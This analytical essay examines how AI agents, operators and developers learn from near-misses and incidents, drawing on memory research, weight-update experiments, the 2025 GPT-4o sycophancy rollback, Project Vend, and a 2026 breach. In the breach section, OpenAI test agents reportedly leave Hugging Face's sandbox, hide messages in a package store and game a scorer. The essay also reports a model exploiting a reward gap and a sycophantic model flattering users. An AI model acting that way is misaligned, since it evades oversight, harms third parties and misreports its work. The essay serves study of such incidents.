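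In these experiments, the researchers had usually given the agent an explicit option, such as declining a contract, following a procedure for abandoning a task or asking a person. Few experiments seem to test whether agents make backups or rehearse a dangerous step unprompted. In much of the published work, the scaffold takes the precaution instead. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a program that examines each shell command before it runs. The program caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. *CARE* (2026) screens commands for danger with fixed rules and refers only the unclear cases to a language model.

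Such checks work whether or not the agent expects trouble, but they cover only the dangers their designers thought of. The command that moved the web shop's database to its new layout was valid and authorized, so a check of the command alone would probably have let it through, and someone still had to foresee that the old code could not read the new layout.

A scaffold can enforce a reserve in the same way. It might withhold the last tenth of the budget until the agent stops working and writes a handover for the engineer, which would preserve some capacity for maneuver even if the agent never expected to need it. The operator still has to forecast how large that reserve should be before knowing how the release will go.

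## Learning from one episode to the next: what agent memory can and cannot do

An operator can decide how large a reserve should be by looking at how earlier releases went. The web shop's agent normally can't, because its weights are fixed and its context ended with the last episode. If the agent spent an hour in March discovering that the old code cannot read the new database layout, it may spend another hour rediscovering this in April.

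What the agent works out in one episode reaches the next only through a written memory or an update to the model's weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers both routes with one update rule, which in simple notation is

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the agent keeps outside them, e for new experience, and U for the procedure that turns experience into an update. In a deployed agent without memory, e changes neither θ nor s.

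Developers have reason to keep the weights θ fixed, because one model serves many operators, updates are expensive, and training on new tasks can cause catastrophic forgetting, a substantial loss of abilities the model learned earlier. *CLaaS* (2026), which describes a service for updating weights during deployment, cites evidence that larger language models forget more. Much of the research on deployed agents therefore leaves the weights unchanged and works on memory.

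### One near-miss, step by step

Suppose the web shop's server is running out of disk space, and the engineer asks the agent to delete last year's product photos. The server has two likely directories, photos_old and photos_archive. The agent prepares to delete photos_old because of its name, but first it lists the contents and finds photos from that morning. The live shop still uses this directory because somebody abandoned a reorganization halfway. The agent deletes photos_archive instead and reports success.

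This is a near-miss in the safety sense, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Some machine-learning papers use the word for a near-success. In *Recycling Failures* (2026), it means a failed attempt in which most of the steps were right. The agent will probably have to clean up the same server again, so remembering the confusion would be useful.

A memory system first has to judge how the episode went. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) use a language model to read the record and label the run a success or a failure without seeing the correct answer. Its labels were right 72.7% of the time on a set of shopping tasks, but the agent's success rate hardly changed when they simulated judges with 70% to 90% accuracy. A better judge wouldn't help with the photos, because "success" is the correct label there.

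Next, a model extracts lessons from the record. In ReasoningBank, each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and some detailed advice. The model draws strategies from successful runs and mistakes to avoid from failed ones. Each run has only one label, success or failure, so the model has to infer which of the run's many actions mattered. From the photo episode it might extract "to free disk space, find and delete directories of old photos", which is accurate but omits the part worth remembering. Because full observations are long, ReasoningBank uses the agent's written reasoning instead. If the agent changed directories without writing down why, the evidence of its mistake would be missing.

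The system then stores the lesson. ReasoningBank simply adds it to the others. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that merges similar lessons and resolves contradictions partly by preferring lessons from successful runs. This preference is a sensible default, but it can't distinguish the photo episode from one in which an agent deleted a directory without looking inside it and happened to be right, because both runs succeeded.

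When a new task arrives, the system usually retrieves the lessons whose source tasks or wording are most similar to it. Small changes in retrieval can determine whether memory helps. Without memory, Fang's agent completed 69.6% of new tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With lessons from sufficiently similar tasks, it completed 72.0%, but a looser similarity threshold combined with a limit of three matches lowered this to 66.7%. Retrieval might also miss a lesson filed under "product photos" when the next request is to tidy the export files, although the risk is the same.

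The agent may also misread a retrieved lesson or use it where it doesn't fit. And lessons go out of date. Once somebody finishes the reorganization, photos_old may be safe to delete, and a warning about it becomes an obstacle. ReasoningBank simply adds new lessons to memory and has no step for removing such a warning.

### From Reflexion to newer methods

Reflexion, an early method from 2023, has an agent write a reflection on a failed attempt and use it in the next one. ExpeL, another early method, derives general rules by comparing failed runs with successful ones, and Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) turns successful runs into reusable procedures. ReasoningBank's main addition was to extract reasoning strategies from both successes and failures. On the shopping tasks, including failures raised ReasoningBank's success rate from 46.5% to 49.7% but lowered AWM's from 44.4% to 42.2%, so failures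 help only if the system can extract lessons from them.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) keeps a playbook of advice in the agent's context and updates it over time. In one set of results, this raised an agent's average score by 5.9 points when the system had feedback on which runs had succeeded and by 4.8 points when it did not. A version that kept updating the playbook during the test, also without that feedback, gained 7.6 points. The gains depend on how well the model reflects on its own work, and weaker models produce noisier reflections.

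Newer systems keep more of the original record. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes WikiTrace, which links each lesson to a summary of the run behind it and to the full run. WikiTrace prompts the agent to look these up when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failure. The method in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) skips the lessons and places whole earlier runs in the context.

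| Method and model | Test | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Web tasks | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| ReasoningBank, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Web tasks | 41.7 | 46.3 |
| ReasoningBank, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Software repair | 54.0 | 57.4 |
| Fang's best method for single tasks, GPT-4.1 | App tasks | 69.6 | 73.8 |
| WikiTrace, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Eight sets of tasks | 79.5 | 90.2 |
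| Whole earlier runs, Qwen3.5-9B | Four environments | 28.8 | 49.4 |

The rows use different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Each result comes from researchers testing their own system or setup. When Lee and colleagues adapted three older methods to their own tests, the gains were much smaller. ReasoningBank scored 81.7, AWM 81.6 and ExpeL 80.3, compared with 79.5 for the agent without memory. On customer-service tasks, all three scored slightly below the agent without memory. The high starting score left less room to improve, and Lee and colleagues built each memory once instead of letting it grow. Still, operators shouldn't expect the gains reported in a method's own paper to carry over to their work.

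Memory may improve consistency more than average success. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, usually with three variants each. When Fang and colleagues used a language model to choose the relevant lessons, the share of single tasks completed rose by only 3.6 percentage points, but the share of scenarios in which the agent completed every variant rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. The scenario figure is probably more relevant to the web shop, which runs much the same release every month.

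### How memory makes agents worse

An average gain can conceal new failures. Lee and colleagues therefore measured two rates separately:

gain = P(success with memory | usual failure without it)

regression = P(failure with memory | usual success without it)

Measuring regression requires a baseline because agents vary from run to run. When Lee's team reran the agent without memory, it failed in 9.7% of cases on tasks it usually solved (in at least two of three runs). Existing memory methods had similar or higher rates. WikiTrace's rate was 4.5%, compared with 6.5% for an agent that received the same lessons without the runs they came from.

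They also examined 355 failures in which the agent had memory but failed a task it had solved all three times without it. A language model judged that 70 came from following a wrong lesson, 41 from applying a valid lesson where it didn't belong, 45 from misusing a lesson, and 28 from following one lesson when the memory contained a better one. It found no link to memory in the other 171. In one case, ExpeL had stored a rule that a household task involving a lamp was finished once an object lay beside the lit lamp. The rule contradicted the run it came from, but the agent had only the rule, followed it and failed.

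A wrong lesson can also spread. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes how an agent retrieves a faulty record, imitates it and stores the result, which then influences later tasks. When the researchers added errors to a driving agent's initial memory, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs, even though the memory stayed fixed. This seems to conflict with ReasoningBank's tolerance for wrong labels. The results may differ because the driving agent copied past records as examples, while ReasoningBank stores general strategies, which can still be sound when the judge mislabeled the runs behind them.

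An agent may relearn a bad lesson after it has been deleted. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Suppose the web shop's agent has a rule that directories ending in "_old" are safe to delete, and follows it successfully ten times. If the engineer removes the rule, the ten runs remain in the memory, and a model that reads them for lessons may well write the same rule again.

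They tested this concern by comparing four kinds of memory over ten rounds of updates, with three models on three sets of tasks. An agent that stored only its past runs succeeded at 53.5% of new tasks on average. Storing only the lessons gave 49.0%, and storing both gave 49.3%. The best result, 59.9%, came from storing the runs, writing advice for each task when needed and then discarding it. In four direct comparisons, discarding the advice beat storing it by 3.3 to 28.0 points. The evidence that errors in earlier lessons cause errors in later ones is weaker. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later lessons, but say that these do not identify a cause.

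These results seem to conflict with Lee's, where stored lessons alone raised the average score from 79.5 to 87.0. But Lee's team wrote the lessons once, from runs without memory, so no lesson could affect the runs used to write other lessons. The effect of memory also depends on the model. In Wang's tests, ExpeL raised success on household tasks from 70.4% to 88.0% with Qwen3-Coder-Next but lowered it from 29.3% to 7.2% with Llama-4-Scout. An operator that adds a memory should test it with the model it uses and keep testing as the memory grows.

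### Updating the weights

Mirtaheri and colleagues compared memory with weight updates on the same tasks. Their agent worked through 109 tasks in four environments: a software repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. It made 16 parallel attempts at each task. The researchers scored the first round before the agent could learn anything from that task, so any gain had to come from earlier, related tasks.

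They tried two ways of updating a small set of added weights. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, makes the actions in better-than-average attempts more likely. SDPO trains the model to imitate the output it produces when given extra information, such as a successful attempt at the same task.

| What changed between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weights, with SDPO | 27.1% |
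| Weights, with GRPO | 37.0% |
| Context, with earlier runs | 49.4% |
| Context and weights, with GRPO | 51.6% |

In this experiment, memory outperformed GRPO and used fewer resources. Combining the two added 2.2 points to the best memory policy, a small gain given the variation between task orders, although the combination beat memory alone under all four policies tested. The experiment used one fairly small model. Mirtaheri and colleagues also note that CLaaS found the opposite ranking on a different task, where the agent had to follow instructions under adversarial conditions.

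The averages don't show how the agents' behavior changed. With earlier runs in the context, agents gradually almost stopped looking up the apps' documentation, which saved time because the documentation had not changed. But in the database environment, they also increasingly submitted answers without running any query to test them, although each new task still required that check. Adding GRPO restored much of this checking while the unnecessary lookups stayed low. In one bill-splitting task, the share of attempts in which the agent read back the payment requests before finishing rose from 6.2% to 43.8%, and the number of attempts that passed rose from 10 of 16 to all 16.

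In the photo example, this result suggests that an agent remembering several successful cleanups may be more likely to skip the listing that saved the live photos.

GRPO would not necessarily correct this, because it scores each attempt relative to the average reward of its group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

An attempt that nearly deleted the live photos and one that chose the right directory immediately both receive the full reward, so they have the same A. If every attempt in the group succeeds, A is zero for all of them, and they contribute nothing to the update. The method also needs an automatic grader and many attempts in fresh copies of the environment, but the web shop has only one live server. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely studied updates that use very few training steps and little computation, which are closer to what is feasible for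 a deployed agent.

### What a near-miss would have to leave behind

Most of these methods depend on a signal that a run went well or badly. *Learning on the Job* (2026) argues that the feedback agents receive in their ordinary work is enough for them to learn from, even with fixed weights. That may be true of errors that annoy a customer or break a test, but the near-deletion produced no complaint, error message or failed test.

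The recovery cost in *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* would probably miss it too, because listing a directory takes one short command. For the next episode to benefit, the scaffold would have to save something like this:

| What to record | In the photo example |
|---|---|
| Intended action | Delete photos_old |
| Reason | The name suggested last year's files |
| Evidence against it | The directory contained photos from that morning |
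| Potential damage | Loss of the live shop's photos, with a backup six days old |
| What exposed the mistake | A listing that no rule required |
| When the note applies | Before deleting any directory on this server |
| When to review it | After somebody finishes the reorganization |

The fifth row matters because the agent may have been lucky. If it lists directories only some of the time, the lesson for the operator is to require it every time.

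The system by Fang and colleagues comes closest to recording such events. It searches successful runs for places where the agent recognized and corrected an error, including corrections made before any outside signal. It turns these into "recovery tips", each with a trigger, the steps to take and a link to the source run. In its main example, however, the agent tries to check out without a payment method and receives an error message, so the run contains an actual failure. The photo episode would leave a trace only if the agent had written down its first choice or its reason for changing it. The published comparisons also don't isolate the effect of recovery tips, because they vary tip scope and retrieval method and combine recovery tips with other kinds. AppWorld scores the final result, so an agent that had fewer near-misses but completed the same tasks would get the same score.

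WikiTrace would preserve the whole episode, including the listing. But because the episode succeeded, the agent would consult the full run only if the lesson lacked detail or contradicted another, or if an action failed. *Sentry* (2026) retrieves a lesson only after diagnosing a failure mid-run, and stores one only after verifying that the recovery worked. That verification should keep many bad lessons out, but a lesson retrieved after a failure would come too late to prevent a deletion, because the photos would already be gone.

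A scaffold could create the missing signal, for example by requiring the agent to propose every destructive command and confirm it in a separate step, and saving a record whenever the agent withdraws the proposal or changes its target. This would miss mistakes that the agent corrects before proposing a command, and someone would have to filter out harmless changes of mind. But the record wouldn't depend on the agent's account of what happened.

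### Whether this is learning in Hollnagel's sense

Hollnagel's test for learning is changed behavior, so a folder of notes doesn't count by itself. The best argument for counting retrieved notes as learning is that they change behavior. Mirtaheri's agents solved more tasks they had not seen before and stopped looking up what they already had on record. It would also be odd to require a change in the model's weights, since organizations often learn by rewriting a procedure or checklist. A hospital whose new checklist prevents an error has learned something, even if the staff still have to read it each time.

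The argument against is that the change is fragile. It lasts only as long as the system retrieves the right note and the agent applies it properly, and either step may fail in the next episode. The model itself is no better at judging directories than before. Behavior can also change for the worse, as when the database agents stopped testing their answers, and Hollnagel presumably did not mean to count that as learning.

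The first argument seems stronger where an operator can show that performance improved. A checklist is fragile in the same way, and an engineer can read and correct the notes. The experiments with large gains also meet Hollnagel's conditions for learning fairly well, since they offer frequent opportunities, similar tasks and a grader that confirms the result, whereas near-misses meet those conditions badly. To test whether the agent learned from the photo episode, the operator would have to recreate the two misleading directories in a test copy, run the agent repeatedly with and without the note, and count how often it first chooses the wrong directory.

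## Learning by developers and operators on the agent's behalf

The web shop doesn't have to rely on its agent to remember the photo directories, because the engineer can change the scaffold so that every request to delete a directory first lists the files changed in the past month. Each new episode will then include that check, even though the model's weights are the same and the agent has no notes about the near-miss. The developer could also train its next model to check a directory's contents before deleting it, which would help every operator that uses the model. In both cases, people learn from the near-miss and change how the agent behaves.

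### How a lesson travels through a company

Before anyone can learn from an incident, someone has to notice it. The agent reported the photo cleanup as a success, so the engineer would learn of the mix-up only by reading the log. The log also has to include the model's written reasoning, because the commands alone look normal.

Next, she has to judge the cause. She might blame the misleading directory name, the colleague who abandoned the reorganization, her own vague request, or the agent's tendency to rely on names. Each diagnosis suggests a different change. Within an afternoon she can rename the directory, rewrite the agent's instructions, add a check to the scaffold, or withdraw the agent's permission to delete. Only the developer can retrain the model. The developer may never hear about her problem, and if it does, it has to weigh that problem against those of its other customers. Business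 contracts often keep an operator's logs out of the developer's training data.

Whoever makes the change then has to test and release it. The delays in this table are rough estimates.

| Step | Who decides | Delay | What may get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the event | Engineer, customer or whoever set the alarms | Seconds to months | Near-misses in successful runs |
| Keeping logs | Operator, or developer for its own tests | Fixed in advance | The agent's reasoning, and anything past its deletion date |
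| Judging the cause | Engineer or incident team | Hours to months | Explanations that nobody checked |
| Choosing a change | Operator for instructions, scaffold and permissions; developer for training and its own evaluations | Hours for instructions, weeks or months for training | Details that matter to only one operator |
| Testing it | Whoever made the change | Hours to weeks | Faults the tests don't cover |
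| Releasing it | Operator or developer | Minutes to days | Old behavior that some users relied on |

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is one of the fullest first-hand accounts of this process. On April 24, 2025, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

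OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend and considered the problem clear by Sunday. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company could act this quickly because it had an older model to go back to. But a rollback doesn't teach the model anything, and it discards whatever the update had improved.

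The likely cause was an attempt to learn from users. For this update, OpenAI had added a reinforcement learning reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. It calls this an early assessment and doesn't report an experiment that isolates any one of the changes.

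Before the release, OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Other staff were researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process, which had no test for sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, so OpenAI released it. The company later concluded that this was the wrong decision, added sycophancy tests to the process, and committed to blocking launches over bad behavior even when the metrics look good.

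Willison (2025), a software developer, compared the account to "a good outage postmortem" in a blog entry. The comparison seems fair, because OpenAI explains both the faulty reward and why a decision that looked reasonable went wrong. The promised changes are harder to assess, because the company published them a few days after the rollback, before it had needed to use them.

The case also shows how many people a single change can affect. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and concedes that one default personality can't suit all of them. The update spread the flattery to these users in two days.

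### Retraining every few hours

Some developers have shortened the loop much further. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, wrote in March 2026 that it could release a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. The training uses users' responses to the model's work, such as whether they keep its edits. A developer that retrains this often can correct a common annoyance the same day, without anyone writing an incident report.

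But the model learns whatever the feedback rewards, and the feedback may omit something important. Cursor originally left invalid tool calls out of its training data. Composer then learned to make such calls on tasks it would probably fail, because it received no penalty when it did. Cursor had to notice this and start counting the invalid calls as bad examples. The photo episode would also be absent from user feedback, since nobody complained.

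### Project Vend: better tools or a better model?

An operator can change a good deal about an agent without retraining it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office. In the first phase the agent, nicknamed Claudius, lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. In the second phase, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, although nobody had trained the model to run a shop.

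Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave the agent software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. The agent could now create payment links to collect money before ordering anything. New instructions required it to check the price and delivery time of each requested product before making an offer. Anthropic counts such mandatory procedures among the most effective changes and likens them to institutional memory.

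It is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from these additions, because Anthropic also replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, kept changing the setup, and noticed that its staff had begun to tire of haggling. It would have had to run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old tools to separate the causes. The cost display and payment links probably helped, since they address specific losses from the first phase, but a better model may also have used them more effectively.

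Anthropic appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to enforce discipline, but this mostly replaced one kind of loss with another. Discounts fell by about 80% and the agents gave away half as many items, but Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price. A manager tracking only discounts would have judged the change a success. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots.

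People also kept stepping in. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until a staff member told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Unless somebody turns that warning into an instruction or a check, an agent without memory could agree to the same deal in a later episode.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, when they were supposed to be solving cybersecurity tests in isolation. They ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

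The agents had been sharing what they found by using an internal store of software packages as a message board. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that people at the company came across signs of this well before the attack.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team observed an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not know about the board |
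| June 27 | An alert led responders to the message board | On-call staff advised that the test run need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of the package store | OpenAI closed that route and rebuilt the store; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | Investigators connected it to Hugging Face on July 20 |

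The attack ran from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI realized its role after it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that they had already been revoked (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

About eight weeks therefore passed between the first sighting and the discovery of the breach. The company had the information but didn't connect it to the decision to resume testing. Similarly, it released the sycophantic update despite the testers' unease and the research on emotional reliance. The technical report acknowledges that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have".

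The July 5 repair also fixed only part of the problem. Rebuilding the store wiped the message board, but some agents ran on a model OpenAI had trained while the board and the internet access were available. By July 8 these agents had found another way to leave messages. OpenAI's later review found that, during a training run that contributed to this model, agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that training had reinforced this behavior. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software, exploited a flaw to copy the original and received a high reward. The model's weights may therefore have retained bad behavior that nobody had intended to teach.

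OpenAI made changes at most of the levels open to it. It quarantined the model's weights, restricted network access, and began training models to report a broken task or stop safely. It now requires automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning in all training and evaluation runs where models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. After the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, which is directly relevant to the June 27 decision.

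These measures delayed training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release and held back its largest planned training run. Its later post *Path to Astra* says the pause lasted two weeks and the large run began again on August 28.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company also says it used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitor better at catching this kind of behavior. A monitor adjusted to one incident should do well on that incident, but the next incident may look different.

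A separate case suggests that telling those affected can take even longer. On June 18, 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance program. OpenAI knew about it in August and informed the government on September 10, 84 days after the access and 10 to 40 days after the company knew. Until then, the portal's operators could not act on what the company knew.

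### Who judges the cause

The remedy depends on the diagnosis, and the people closest to an incident may have reasons to prefer one diagnosis. OpenAI therefore invited two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to examine the breach. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent six days on site, took no payment and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, but could not query the model that had done most of the damage. Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to seven questions, which excluded how the behavior arose in training and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they could say whether it had removed anything important.

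Even this limited review changed the explanation of the incident. OpenAI names agents looking up solutions online as a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, because many already had an answer but believed the scorer would reject how they had got it. OpenAI's account also describes this motive, so the two accounts differ partly in emphasis. But the difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would do little about agents that are trying to deceive the scorer.

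One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong called the investigation's terms extremely restrictive and asked for investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. METR had itself asked for more in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. An operator can't leave an agent unchanged for that long, so it makes sense to contain the problem first and treat the early diagnosis as provisional.

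Investigators can also test a diagnosis by repeating an episode with one thing changed. OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during these cybersecurity tasks. When it added the scaffold and system prompt that ChatGPT uses, the tendency fell by a factor of more than 100, with no new training. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the result is better evidence for a remedy than a plausible but untested explanation.

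### Incident reports written by models

Lorin Hochstein, who writes Surfing Complexity, objects to letting models write incident reports. Hochstein (2026), in *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future*, accepts that models can help gather the data, but argues that people discover the gaps in their understanding when they try to explain an event in their own words. If a model writes the explanation, nobody has to check whether it fits the evidence. Mistakes in code tend to show up when somebody runs it, but an incident report has no obvious test. Hochstein adds that the model may invent a connection between two systems or miss one that mattered, and that it will not talk to the people involved.

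Some evidence supports the factual part of this worry. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, ran experiments with 18 security analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that the models wrote alone omitted critical details in 35% of cases and contained inaccuracies in 42%. When analysts and models worked together, the summaries took less effort and were easier to read. The study dates from 2025, and newer models presumably make fewer such errors. Hochstein's main argument would hold even if the model were perfectly accurate, because the engineer would still have skipped the thinking.

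Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach, to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Still, the investigators say they could not have done the work in the available time without the agents.

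For the web shop, a model could reasonably search the logs and assemble a timeline, while the engineer writes down what she thinks caused the event and which evidence would prove her wrong. Her part will take an hour or two. She is also the only one who can ask her colleague why the reorganization stopped.

### Near-misses that nobody reports

Most near-misses never get as far as a report. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent has one near-miss in every 1,000 episodes and that all its operators together run 100,000 episodes a day:

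near-misses per day = 100,000 / 1,000 = 100

near-misses in a random 1% of the logs = 0.01 × 100 = 1

If one episode in 1,000 is a near-miss, reviewers who read 1,000 randomly chosen logs a day would come across about one, and they would still have to recognize it. If misleading directory names cause 2% of near-misses, such a case would appear in the sample about once every 50 days. Reviewers would find more near-misses by selecting logs likely to contain them than by reading more logs at random. If the scaffold flagged 500 episodes a day in which the agent withdrew a destructive command, and 40 of these were near-misses, reviewers would find 40 times as many with half the reading.

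A company that starts looking for incidents will appear to get worse. Great Circle's *The incident metrics mirage* (2026), a consultant's post about incident management in general, argues that the number of incidents measures how willing people are to declare one. If a web shop's reported near-misses rise from none to five a month, staff may just have started noticing them, and a manager who punishes the increase will probably get fewer reports.

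Aviation has dealt with this problem for decades. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report near-misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976, so reports don't go directly to the regulator that could punish the sender. NASA removes identifying details and publishes warnings and lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days generally escapes a penalty, although this does not apply to accidents or crimes.

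Most reporting duties for AI start at a higher level of harm. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines by results such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. California gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which mainly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk. Neither rule covers the photo episode. Wei and Heim's framework for designing AI incident reporting defines incidents more broadly, as events that "did or could have caused harm", which would include it. The framework also covers how to enforce reporting and whether reporters stay anonymous.

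Public collections of incident reports can't fill the gap. The tracker in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database, so it can only show trends in events that somebody has reported. Even Anthropic learned of its own models' intrusions only when it reviewed old test runs.

A confidential reporting system for AI would need to protect the engineer who gave an agent too much access and the company that employs her, since the agent has no license to lose. Both have reason to fear disclosure. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after the company's disclosures. A subpoena may be appropriate after a breach of another company, and aviation's confidential reporting doesn't shield accidents either. But for events that harmed nobody, confidentiality seems worth the loss of publicity, because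 otherwise there would probably be no report.

### What one fix for every copy can and cannot do

The best reason to let developers do much of the learning is that training can spread a lesson more evenly than any human organization can. If a developer trains a model to inspect directories before deleting them, every copy of the new version may do so from the day of its release, whereas a pilot who reads about a near-miss improves only their own flying.

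An update's mistakes spread as widely as its improvements. Suppose the new version prevents all 100 daily near-misses but introduces a different fault in one of every 5,000 episodes. A test of 1,000 episodes has an 82% chance of showing no case of the new fault, which would then occur about 20 times a day. Releasing the version to a small share of users first limits the damage if someone is checking for the right kind of fault. OpenAI tried its sycophantic update on a small group first, but the group liked it, so their response gave no warning of the problem.

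General training also can't cover facts specific to the web shop. The developer can teach its model that directory names can be misleading, but not that photos_old is currently live. The operator has to keep such knowledge in its own instructions, checks or agent memory, and test them again whenever the developer replaces the model. The operator can easily forget to retest when the developer doesn't announce the change. OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the April 2025 update and that its release notes lacked enough detail.

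The claim that "the agent cannot learn" is therefore true of a single deployed copy with fixed weights and no memory. But the deployment as a whole can behave differently within hours of somebody changing the instructions, and a model in training can pick up habits that its developer didn't want and hasn't noticed. Hollnagel's test for learning is whether behavior has changed, so the web shop has learned from the photo episode if the listing happens every time, even though the scaffold does the listing.

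The agent cannot start this process by itself, so the speed of learning depends on how soon a person notices the fault. At OpenAI, the first warning took about 55 days to reach somebody who could act. A fault that occurs twice a day would occur 110 times in that period. An operator can take this delay into account when it sets permissions. If the web shop could not tolerate even one repeat of a mistake, its agent should not be able to take that action alone, however quickly the developer promises to fix the model.

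## Exhaustion and fixation in a single agent on a long task

Developers and operators can correct a fault between episodes, but an agent can also fail during a long episode, after hours of work that looked fine. Woods and Branlat describe three patterns of failure in adaptive systems. A system can exhaust its capacity to adapt, which they call decompensation. It can get stuck in outdated behaviors because it relies too much on past successes. Its parts can also work at cross-purposes, but that takes at least two parties, so a single agent mainly faces the first two patterns. Woods and Branlat draw their examples from urban firefighting and crisis management, so showing that a program fails in the same ways requires separate evidence.

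### How compensation hides a growing problem

Decompensation has two phases. First, a system compensates for a growing disturbance, so performance looks normal while the system uses up its capacity to compensate. Once that capacity runs out, performance collapses quickly. In 1985, for example, an engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot kept the wings roughly level by applying more and more correction as the aircraft slowed. When the captain switched the autopilot off, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control.

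An agent can run into the same trouble with tokens. Suppose the web shop's agent has to convert its product records to a new format in 100 steps. It has 200,000 tokens and each step uses 1,500, which leaves 50,000 to spare. Every tenth step produces a fault. The first repair uses 2,000 tokens, the next 4,000, then 6,000 and so on, perhaps because the agent has to recheck more converted records each time.

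| Faults repaired | Cost of latest repair | Tokens left | Needed for remaining steps | Spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 164,000 | 120,000 | 44,000 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 143,000 | 105,000 | 38,000 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 95,000 | 75,000 | 20,000 |
| 6 | 12,000 | 68,000 | 60,000 | 8,000 |
| 7 | 14,000 | 39,000 | 45,000 | −6,000 |
| 8 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 30,000 | −22,000 |

After the seventh repair, every step and every repair has succeeded, but the agent can no longer finish the task because it will run out of tokens around step 85. An engineer who watches only the success rate will see 100% until then.

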